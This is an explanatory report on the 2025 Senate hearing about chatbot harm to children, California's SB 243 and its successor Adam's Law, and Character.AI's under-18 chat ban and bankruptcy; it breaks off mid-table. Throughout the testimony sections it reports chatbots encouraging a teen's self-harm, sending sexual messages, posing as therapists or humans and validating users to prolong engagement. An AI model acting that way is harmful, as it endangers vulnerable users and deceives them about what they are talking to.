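# Character.AI's under-18 chat ban and California's SB 243 after the September 2025 Senate hearing

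## The September 2025 hearing and what its witnesses asked for

On 16 September 2025, three parents and two experts told a subcommittee of the US Senate how chatbots had harmed children. Within seven weeks, California's governor had signed SB 243, a state law on safety measures for companion chatbots, and Character.AI had announced a ban on open-ended chat for users under 18. Character.AI is a platform on which people chat with artificial characters, and "open-ended chat" is its name for free conversation with one. California has since replaced SB 243's rules for minors with a stricter statute, Adam's Law, signed in September 2026. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

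### Character.AI and the companion chatbot

In ordinary usage, a companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for company, rather than to get an answer as they would from a search engine or homework tool. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate (Torney, 2025), Robbie Torney said its main purpose is to meet social needs such as companionship or romance. Torney directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that campaigns on children's safety online. He said these products keep people talking by using the first person, describing feelings, validating whatever the user feels and asking follow-up questions. He also counts ChatGPT as a companion when a teenager turns to it for emotional support, although OpenAI built it as a general assistant. SB 243 has its own legal definition of a companion chatbot.

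Character.AI is a dedicated companion app. Its users make the characters, many modelled on celebrities or fictional figures, and anyone can chat with them. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in November 2021 after leaving Google. According to Contrary Research, a site that profiles start-ups for investors, Google's reluctance to release their conversational technology had frustrated them, and their first chatbots included travel planners and language tutors. Shazeer was already well known in the field for co-writing the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

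In August 2024 both founders returned to Google. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported that Google also received a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's language models. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) adds that the deal bought out existing investors. Character Technologies continued under an interim chief executive. Senator Dick Durbin told the hearing that Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back. Because of this history, the parents who sued Character Technologies also named Google as a defendant.

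The app's intended audience included minors. Two of the mothers at the hearing said the company had marketed it as suitable for children 12 and over, and one of them recalled that Apple's app store rated it "12 plus" in 2023. Common Sense Media's researchers put the age at 13.

### The lawsuits before the hearing

Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, was the first to sue. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at the age of 14, after months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google for wrongful death. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), the complaint accused the company of programming chatbots to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case,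 arguing among other things that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech.

In May 2025 the judge let nearly all of the lawsuit go forward, dismissing only a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The Center for Humane Technology, which sides with the plaintiffs, interprets the ruling in its *Litigation Case Study* as showing that the law can treat AI as a product, which would open the way to ordinary product liability. But the ruling came at an early stage, when the allegations had not been proved and the judge was deciding only whether they would support a claim if true.

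A mother from East Texas, who uses the pseudonym Jane Doe, sued the same defendants in late 2024 over harm to her son. Her case soon left public view. The company argued that the boy had accepted, at 15, a contract that sent disputes to arbitration (a private alternative to court) and capped the company's liability at $100. Doe told the senators that the company then declined to take part in the arbitration. Several senators described the $100 as an offer to the family, and Doe agreed when the chairman did so, but her opening statement describes it as a limit in the contract.

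Matthew and Maria Raine, of Orange County, California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after using ChatGPT for about six months. The parents of a 13-year-old filed a fourth case, against Character.AI, on the day of the hearing, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Their daughter, Juliana Peralta, whom Torney named in his opening statement, had died in 2023. Senator Amy Klobuchar said Juliana's parents learned of the chatbot conversations only in 2025.

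### The testimony

The hearing lasted under two hours. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired it, and Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), shows that the witnesses testified under oath and that no company was there to answer them. Hawley said he had invited company representatives, including Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. The parents' claims about the chatbots are therefore sworn allegations, supported in places by chat extracts that Hawley displayed on posters.

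Two of the three parents had lost a son. Doe's son was alive and in a residential treatment centre, where staff watched him constantly. Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) makes this distinction, but not all press accounts do. Hawley's own press office wrote loosely of "several parents who lost their children".

Doe said that Character.AI chatbots had sent her son sexual messages, encouraged him to harm himself and told him that his parents were to blame. She said one chatbot had called killing his parents an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The family had set those limits, turned on parental controls and kept him off social media, but he still spent months using the app, which is the part of her account most relevant to policy.

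Garcia described a chatbot that played her son's romantic partner and another that claimed to be a licensed therapist. She said that when he wrote about suicidal thoughts, nothing on the platform directed him to a human or alerted an adult. She had still not read his last messages, because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

Raine's case differed in that Adam had started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork, and his parents knew it only as that. Raine said it became Adam's closest confidant within months and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Klobuchar drew out another detail from Raine's written statement, that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline a number of times and the conversations had continued. If that is right, a crisis protocol (a procedure for preventing suicide content and sending users at risk to a crisis service) would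 have had to do more than display a phone number to make a difference to Adam.

The two experts tried to show that these families were not exceptions. Torney drew on tests that Common Sense Media ran with a Stanford laboratory, using accounts made to look like 14-year-olds' accounts. Most of his findings concerned Meta's chatbot, which offered appropriate help in only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide or self-harm. He ranked Meta and Character.AI as the worst companies his group had tested. He also said that as a conversation grows, its history crowds the safety instructions out of the model's working memory, which weakens protections for the heaviest users.

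Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, argued that puberty makes the brain unusually sensitive to social feedback before self-control has caught up, and that a chatbot that always agrees supplies such feedback without limit. He added that time with chatbots displaces the small conflicts with friends through which teenagers learn empathy and compromise. Most of this reasoning rests on research into human relationships. In *Written Testimony*, Prinstein (2025) argued that decades of such research justify acting before long-term studies of chatbots exist, and acknowledged that several of the papers he cited were preprints or preliminary data. When asked about lasting effects, he told the senators that the field badly needed more research. His case for precaution is reasonable, but it cannot establish how often chatbots cause serious harm.

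### How many teenagers use companions

Torney also testified that three in four teenagers were already using AI companions and that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. Senators took up both numbers, which come from separate surveys done a year apart on different subjects.

The first figure, three in four, is rounded from 72%. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025, and 72% had used an AI companion at least once. About half (52%) used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. The definition shown to respondents excluded homework helpers but included ChatGPT when used as a companion. Asked how they used or viewed companions, 46% of all respondents chose "a tool or program", while 33% reported some social use, from practising conversation to romance. EMARKETER's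 *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) notes that about a third of the sample came from a panel that was not randomly selected. "Three in four have tried one" would be a fair summary of the survey, but "three in four are using them" is too strong.

The 37% figure covers generative AI of every kind, including image generators and search engines with AI-written results, not just companions. It comes from a 2024 survey of 1,045 pairs of parents and teenagers. Common Sense Media's *New Report Shows Students Are Embracing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 37% of parents whose teenager had reported using such a tool thought their child had done so. The survey did not measure how many parents knew about a companion.

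Common Sense Media was not neutral either, since it was already backing legislation to ban companions for minors when it published the 72% figure. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check. It reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. In that survey, 64% of the teenagers used chatbots and about half of the parents said their teenager did, a much smaller gap in awareness. Only 16% of the teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12%, still a very large number of people, had used one for emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann had also found that 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support, so the two surveys agree quite well on the use that worried the witnesses most.

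The share may have grown. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI and that over a third of those users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. However, the ages and the wording differ too much for a direct comparison.

### What the witnesses wanted

Each witness came with requests, and Senator Katie Britt later asked all five what one thing they most wanted from Congress or the companies. The written *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) contains the fullest list, with six demands. In her spoken statement, Garcia asked Congress more generally to make companies put safety and transparency before profit, and she criticized Character.AI for lacking safeguards and crisis protocols. "Age assurance" in the table means any method of determining or estimating a user's age.

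| Witness | Requests in prepared statements | Answer to Senator Britt |
|---|---|---|
| Doe | Safety testing and third-party certification before release; online safety legislation for children; access to courts instead of closed arbitration | Safeguards before release, so that parents can trust an age rating |
| Garcia | Intact state product liability and consumer protection law; no romantic or sensual output to children; age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols; parents' access to their children's data; no free-speech defence for child exploitation; further investigation of the industry | Testing before release; disclosure of company research; age verification that keeps under-18s off chatbots |
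| Raine | A guarantee from OpenAI that ChatGPT is safe, or withdrawal of GPT-4o, the model Adam used | Parental controls as a bare minimum; models with a built-in refusal to discuss self-harm and suicide |
| Torney | Age assurance and limits on companion access under 18; liability for harm to children; safety testing and public reporting of failures; freedom for states to legislate | Age assurance and no companions for minors |
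| Prinstein | Persistent disclosure that the user is talking to AI; no posing as psychologists or therapists; privacy by default for minors and no sale of their data; protection against deepfakes | Frequent reminders that AI is not human; no posing as therapists; no use or sale of children's data; clear rules on liability |

Only a minority of the witnesses asked for minors to be kept away from AI companions altogether. Torney's prepared text spoke of limiting access, but when Britt asked, he went further and said a plain "no" to it. Garcia's written list included age assurance but not the exclusion of under-18s, which she asked for in the same round of answers. Doe said she was not against AI and wanted safeguards, which she compared to seat belts. Raine questioned why young people needed AI companionship at all, but he doubted that an age rule would fix the problem, because he would not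 want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son. He pointed out that ChatGPT already refused to discuss some political topics, so OpenAI evidently knew how to make it refuse.

Liability had wider support. Every witness but Raine asked for it in some form, and both Hawley and Durbin said that the prospect of paying damages would change companies' conduct faster than anything else. Durbin announced a bill, the AI LEAD Act, to create a federal right to sue AI companies. Prinstein said that the harm lies in functions that keep children engaged and lead them to believe they are talking to a person, and that lawmakers can regulate those functions without touching content. His argument bears on the free-speech defence in Garcia's case. When Klobuchar asked whether any witness favoured stopping the states from regulating AI, none did.

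Two days later, on 18 September, Hawley wrote to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, widening an inquiry into Meta that the subcommittee had opened in August. The letter, reproduced in his *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), gave the companies until 17 October to hand over documents on their chatbot policies. Hawley also wrote that more than seventy percent of American children "are now using AI chatbots", whereas Common Sense Media had asked teenagers whether they had ever tried a companion.

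## What SB 243 requires and how Adam's Law changes it

California's legislature passed SB 243 before the parents testified in Washington. The final vote was on 11 September 2025, according to *Senate Bill No. 243*, a page on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October. Its main author was Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York had already enacted a law on companion chatbots, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's as the first with protections tailored to minors.

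### What the law covers and what operators must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like replies, and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. An operator is anyone who makes a platform with such chatbots available to a user in California.

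The definition has three exclusions. The first covers bots used only for customer service, technical help or a business's own work. The second covers video-game characters that give only replies related to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual conduct. The third covers stand-alone smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship and whose output is unlikely to provoke an emotional response from the user.

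Whether ChatGPT falls under the definition matters because Adam Raine used ChatGPT. The definition does not require a maker to have intended companionship, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an explanation for the law firm ZwillGen, conclude that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Legislative staff have classified ChatGPT differently. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) contrasted it with companion products, but a year later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) counted ChatGPT and Google's Gemini among the systems that can be companions.

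Operators have some duties to every user. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is artificial. The operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Operators may not run a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol, which they must publish. The protocol must aim to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and it must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. Adam reportedly received a hotline notice several times, but a notice alone would probably not meet the requirement, since the referral is only one part of the protocol. The statute does not specify how well a protocol has to work.

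Further duties apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, a condition known as a knowledge standard. The law does not require operators to find out anyone's age. When these duties apply, the operator must tell the user that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours of continuing conversation, it must remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexual visual material and statements that directly tell the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Written sexual messages, such as those Jane Doe said her son received, are not covered unless they include such a statement.

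From 1 July 2027, operators must file an annual report with California's Office of Suicide Prevention that gives the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describes their protocols for dealing with suicidal ideation. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law offers no guidance on which methods qualify.

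SB 243 relies on a private right of action and has no civil penalties. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue without waiting for a public authority. They can seek an injunction, legal fees, and damages equal to their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### A seven-hour conversation

In 2026, SB 243 requires operators to send reminders only to users they know are minors. If a 15-year-old chats with a companion for seven hours and no reminder appears, the operator has broken no rule on reminders unless it knew the user was a minor. A date of birth entered at sign-up would presumably count as knowledge. A 15-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth would have no right to reminders unless the operator learned in some other way that the user was a minor.

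If the operator does know, it missed two reminders, one due by the end of the third hour and another by the end of the sixth. The family still could not sue over the missed reminders alone. Assembly Judiciary Committee staff explained that "injury in fact" means concrete harm, actual or imminent, so a missing notice supports a claim only if it led to such harm. Their example was a chatbot that fails to give a crisis referral to a user who then has a mental health episode. The 15-year-old's family would need to show something like self-harm or a worsened psychiatric condition and link it to the missing reminders. That may well be harder than linking it to what the chatbot wrote.

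The minimum award would then depend on how a court counted violations. It would be $2,000 if each missed reminder is a violation and $1,000 if the whole session is one violation. The statute does not specify which count applies. The difference matters only when the actual losses are small. A family that proved losses of $20,000 would recover $20,000 either way, and the committee's staff expected nearly every viable claim to exceed the minimum.

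### What the amendments removed

The bill that the Judiciary Committee considered in July 2025 was stricter in most respects.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is artificial | All users, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours | All users, but only where a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors |
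| Techniques that increase use | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more engagement | No rule |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Annual reports | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How many crisis referrals the operator issued, and its protocols |
| Exclusions | Customer service bots | Also other business tools, restricted video-game bots and some smart speakers |
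| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures for known minors |

Many of the cuts came in amendments on 4 September, a week before the final vote. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) lists the narrower notices, the removal of audits and the new exemptions, and notes that the bill lost some of its support because of these changes.

The change to the reports removed a count of how often chatbots raise the subject of suicide, which would have shown whether what Matthew Raine described to the Senate happens across a platform. Judiciary Committee staff had warned that compulsory counts might violate the First Amendment, and a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate controversial speech. This may be why legislators dropped the counts.

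Three days after the amendments, the advocacy group Tech Oversight told Padilla that it could no longer support the bill. In *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025), it warned that the weakened version could give parents "a false sense of protection". The group objected to the reduced notices, the exemptions, the loss of audits and the wait until 2027 for reports. It also argued that operators could easily ignore a rule that depended on their knowing a minor's age. Wong and Christopher's *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots* (2025) reported that Common Sense Media also withdrew its support, and KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) reported that the state's paediatricians' association did too.

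The complaint about exemptions is the weakest of these, because SB 243 still covers a game character that can hold a conversation about self-harm. The complaint about the knowledge requirement is much stronger, because an operator that never learns its users' ages owes a child only what it owes an adult.

Megan Garcia, who had campaigned for the bill with Senator Steve Padilla, welcomed the law. In a press release from his office, she said California had ensured that companion chatbots could not talk to a child about suicide. This overstates the law's effect, since it requires a protocol but cannot guarantee the result.

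Technology companies thought the bill still went too far. A coalition led by the trade group TechNet called its definition of a companion chatbot too broad. The coalition asked whether a chatbot that runs a mock job interview is meeting a "social need", and whether recalling earlier questions amounts to a relationship. It also wanted the attorney general to enforce the law instead of private plaintiffs, who might sue over a glitch that skipped one reminder. The injury requirement largely addresses the concern about lawsuits, but the line between an assistant and a companion remains unclear.

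The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to an earlier draft of the bill on civil liberties grounds. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) quotes the group's argument that the limits on rewards restricted speech and that the required suicide protocol was too vague. Legislators later removed the limits on rewards but never specified what makes a protocol sufficient.

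Padilla had answered some of the objections in committee before the September amendments. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* reported that he agreed the courts were badly overloaded but insisted on a remedy specific to this harm. He said that society had waited too long to act on social media and that children should not be test subjects for new products.

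Senator Steve Padilla seems to have answered the child-safety groups with further bills rather than a public defence of the amendments. In a 2026 press release from his office promoting SB 300, he called SB 243 "only the beginning". SB 300 would have extended the rule on sexual content for known minors beyond visual material. According to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), the bill went to the inactive file on 30 August 2026, a day before Adam's Law passed.

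### The veto of AB 1064

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill written by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and sponsored by Common Sense Media. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that the bill originally also covered social scoring and some facial recognition, but by September only the rules on companion chatbots remained.

AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. These included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating; offering therapy without professional supervision; having sexual exchanges with a child; and putting validation of the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

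In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Newsom called such interactions abhorrent but thought the restrictions were so broad that they might keep minors off conversational AI altogether. He argued that teenagers would have to live with AI and needed to learn to use it safely and judge what it produces. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

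The disagreement centered on the words "foreseeably capable". Under that test, an operator could break the law because of what its chatbot might do, no matter how hard the operator had tried to prevent it. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association gave the example of weight-loss tips, which are harmless to most people but could encourage an eating disorder in a user whose illness the chatbot cannot know about. Developers cannot rule out every bad reply from a language model, so Newsom's fear of an unintended ban was plausible, particularly for general-purpose chatbots.

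The bill's supporters attributed the harms to deliberate design, because companies choose to simulate attachment. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Its witness had told the Senate that minors should not have AI companions at all, so the organisation would have had little objection to an effective ban on them.

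### SB 243's first year

A limited search found no lawsuit under SB 243 during 2026. Kentucky sued Character Technologies that year, but not under California's law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the case as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The apparent absence of SB 243 claims is weak evidence of compliance, because plaintiffs have to prove injury and the law leaves other legal duties intact, so families can still bring product liability claims like Garcia's.

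There is also no evidence yet on whether the law works. TechNet told legislators in mid-2026 that there was "no empirical record" by which to judge it. TechNet was arguing against further regulation, but the reporting schedule supports its point. Operators' first reports are not due until July 2027, so legislators rewrote the rules for minors before they had any of the data SB 243 was meant to produce.

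### Adam's Law

The bill that Newsom had promised built on a ballot measure on chatbots that Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed early in 2026. The two sponsors halted that effort after other child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure's content and how they had drafted it. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assembly member Buffy Wicks then took the bill through the legislature. It passed by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Adam Raine's parents supported the bill, which is named after him. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

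The largest change is to the knowledge standard. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators either determine every user's age or give all users the protections meant for children. Few general-purpose services are likely to choose the second option, because they would have to keep the children's time limits on each account until they actually know that the user is an adult.

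Operators will mostly determine app users' ages from a signal sent by the operating system. Eichen and Leong explain that another California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, then pass one of four age brackets to the app: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Where there is no usable signal, as may happen in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. Under the attorney general's draft rules, operators may use identity documents or age estimates from a face, but may not rely on a user's own statement of age.

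Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators that admit children must assess its risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. By default, the chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations in later ones or send the child push notifications, and the child may chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents must be able to block access for a child under 16. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

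Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or conscious, and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Much of this resembles the vetoed AB 1064, but compliance with Adam's Law depends on whether the operator took reasonable measures, whereas under AB 1064 it depended on whether the chatbot was capable of the behaviour. A service can therefore admit teenagers without guaranteeing that its chatbot will never behave in these ways.

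Adam's Law also brings back independent audits. Chatbots already on the market must have their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Operators with annual gross revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, so the largest companies will have to pay for audits first, and smaller companion apps may not have to for years.

An operator that excludes minors avoids nearly all of Adam's Law's requirements. It must only determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, although SB 243's duties to all users still apply. This gives companies a reason to follow Character.AI in banning under-18s from open-ended chat instead of building a version suitable for them.

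Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors without delaying the deletion. On a plain reading, those rules lapse on 1 January, leaving six months in which neither statute requires break reminders or measures against sexual content for minors. The gap looks accidental. TechNet had complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of rules, and deleting the older set solved that problem without allowing for the new set's later start.

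The 15-year-old's seven-hour session would be treated differently depending on its date:

| Date of session | Operator's duty to a known 15-year-old | Private lawsuit | Public penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Reminder at least every three hours | Proof of injury; at least $1,000 per violation | None under SB 243 |
| January to June 2027 | No reminder; SB 243's duties to all users remain | None for missing reminders | None for missing reminders |
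| From 1 July 2027 | Stop after one hour unless a parent has changed the limit; periodic notices that the chatbot is AI | Proof of actual harm; no minimum award | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |

For families, the new right to sue is narrower in some ways. It has no $1,000 minimum, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress. It also covers only certain duties, including the crisis protocol, the default settings and the measures against harmful replies. The greater change is that public prosecutors can now seek penalties, which do not depend on proof that a child was injured. An operator could therefore be penalized for a missed safeguard that no family could sue over under SB 243.

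## How Character.AI's ban on under-18 chat worked and what followed

On 29 October 2025, sixteen days after Newsom signed SB 243, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. The law would have let the company keep offering chat to teenagers.

### What minors lost and kept

The ban took effect over four weeks. According to Fortune (2025), Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and planned to keep lowering that limit before ending open-ended chat by 25 November. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also dates the full ban to 25 November, though Kentucky's attorney general later gave the date as 24 November.

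Minors could no longer talk to characters or create them, but they kept their accounts. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a news report on the announcement, says they could still read their old conversations. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* says they could also still generate images, with safety limits. The ban did not require minors to leave the app, though SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as barring them and expected about a tenth of the app's users to leave.

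In place of chat, the company promised ways to make videos, stories and streams with characters. In Stories, a user picks characters and sets up a scenario for them to act out. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent, described what minors could make as "one-time stories or videos". Because a teenager using Stories directs a scene rather than confiding in a character for months, as Sewell Setzer had, the feature removes much of what the parents had described to the Senate. The scenes can still be violent or sexual.

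The company also announced an AI Safety Lab, a non-profit that would research safety in AI entertainment. It did not mention the lab in its October 2026 post about its bankruptcy or its December post about the sale, and it is unclear whether the lab was ever set up.

### How the age check works

Until then, a child could pass as an adult by entering a false date of birth. To find such users, the company combined a model built in-house with outside tools such as Persona, a firm that verifies identities, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The check has up to four steps:

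1. The in-house model estimates whether the user is an adult. It draws on the type of character the user chooses, the user's conversations and other activity, and information from linked social media accounts.
2. Users whom the model classes as adults carry on as before. Those it classes as minors move to the under-18 version straight away.
3. A user who disputes the result can submit a selfie as proof of age.
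4. If the selfie does not settle the matter, Persona asks for an identity document.

PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, drew part of this description from a company employee's Reddit posts. The company says it never sees the documents.

When the model mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult loses open-ended chat until they verify their age with a selfie or document. A minor mistaken for an adult keeps full access, and nothing triggers another age check. Setting the model to classify more users as minors means it misses fewer minors but wrongly restricts more adults.

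The company's error rates are unclear, but a hypothetical example shows how even a fairly accurate model could restrict many adults and miss many minors. Suppose 18 million users give an adult's age, but 1 million of them are really minors. A model that catches 90% of those minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would restrict 900,000 minors and 850,000 adults. Almost half of the restricted users would be adults, and 100,000 minors would keep chatting.

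Restricting users first and hearing appeals afterwards is safer for children, but it makes adults prove their age and reduces privacy. An adult mistaken for a minor may have to send a photograph or an identity document to an outside firm, and the model has already used everyone's conversations to guess their ages.

On 25 November, the day of the deadline, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the age checks were limited to the United States, where the company was introducing them gradually. Users in Brazil, New Zealand and Canada said their apps worked as before, and some American adults had seen no request for proof of age. These accounts suggest that the ban was not enforced equally everywhere that day, but they are weak evidence because adults whom the model classifies correctly never see a request.

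### How many minors the ban affected

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban, and under 10% of them, or fewer than about 2 million, had reported being minors. The true number of minors was probably higher, since minors have more reason than adults to lie about their age.

The company could draw on more than what users said about their age. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA*, a Georgetown Law report, examined Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI under a Colorado privacy law that covers platforms which know, or wilfully disregard, that a user is under 18. It identified five practices related to users' ages, including asking for an age at sign-up and sending age data in network traffic. The report came out in September 2025, before the company announced its new model.

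A year later, KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) put the platform's monthly users at roughly 12 million, at least 2 million of them children. If both numbers are right, the ban did little to reduce the number of children on the platform, even though total use fell by about 40%. However, the 2 million may not be a count of active children. It is close to the 2.1 million US accounts that state attorneys general said were registered to minors, which can include accounts nobody uses any more.

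### Praise and doubts

Child-safety advocates praised the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned age check and about whether the ban would address harms from chatbots more generally.

The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Megan Garcia, worried that the ban would cut off young users who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. The shrinking daily limit gave teenagers four weeks to adjust, but that may be too little for someone who has come to treat a character as a partner or therapist. The group also objected that the company had kept the design features that create dependence, which affect adults too. Matthew Raine had raised the same concern at the Senate hearing.

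Futurism, a technology news site, noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. The missing research is the more serious omission because, without it, parents and regulators could not judge how risky open-ended chat had been for most teenagers, or whether Stories would be safer. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, reportedly declined to discuss the lawsuits. He told The New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment" and that the company had much better ways to serve them.

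A ban also gives teenagers more reason to evade an age check than a milder rule would. According to the *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, minors may have less incentive to get round a check that gives them safer default settings than one that blocks them, provided the safer settings do not spoil the service. Character.AI removed the feature that its users mainly came for, so its age check has to withstand more attempts to get round it than a check that only switched on break reminders.

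### The settlements and Kentucky's lawsuit

In January 2026, Character Technologies agreed to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's. The settlement spared Garcia a trial, but it also meant her case would end without a verdict on whether the chatbot was a defective product. Egypt Independent lists pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources among the safety changes the company made after the lawsuits.

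Kentucky sued on 8 January. Attorney General Russell Coleman's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company and its two founders of unfair and deceptive practices and of selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Unlike the families, Coleman did not name Google as a defendant. Most of the alleged conduct resembles what the parents had described, including sexual role-play and chatbots that call themselves therapists. Coleman also criticized the ban.

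He argued first that the company had removed only one harmful feature. He said Stories lets minors set up scenes that depict explicit and romantic relationships and violence. If that is accurate, the company ended long private exchanges but kept the kind of content that Jane Doe complained about. A scene between two characters is less personal than a message addressed to the child, so the risk of attachment is probably lower, but that would do little to reassure a parent who objects to sexual material.

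Coleman also argued that the restriction applied only to users who reported being under 18, and that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false date of birth. This contradicts the company, which says it uses the model to detect minors whatever age they give. Both claims could be partly true. A new account with an adult's date of birth has no history for the model to analyze, so a child might chat freely until enough evidence built up. Testing new accounts would help settle the question, but until someone publishes such a test, Coleman's claim remains an allegation by one side in a lawsuit.

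By October 2026, Character.AI's chief executive had told a court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company, according to KQED. The company also announced further safety measures that year. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) describes these as more help for users who express thoughts of self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users.

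### Why the company went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. This US procedure lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or is sold under court supervision. In its post *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell the platform as a working service and would otherwise wind it down. Investors had valued the business at $1 billion in 2023.

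Colin Adams, Anand's successor, explained the failure in a sworn declaration. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), a post on an anonymously run site, repeats the main figures from 404 Media's reporting on that declaration. The table's monthly averages for 2026 are the eight-month totals of $56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for staff, divided by eight.

| Item | Amount per month |
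|---|---|
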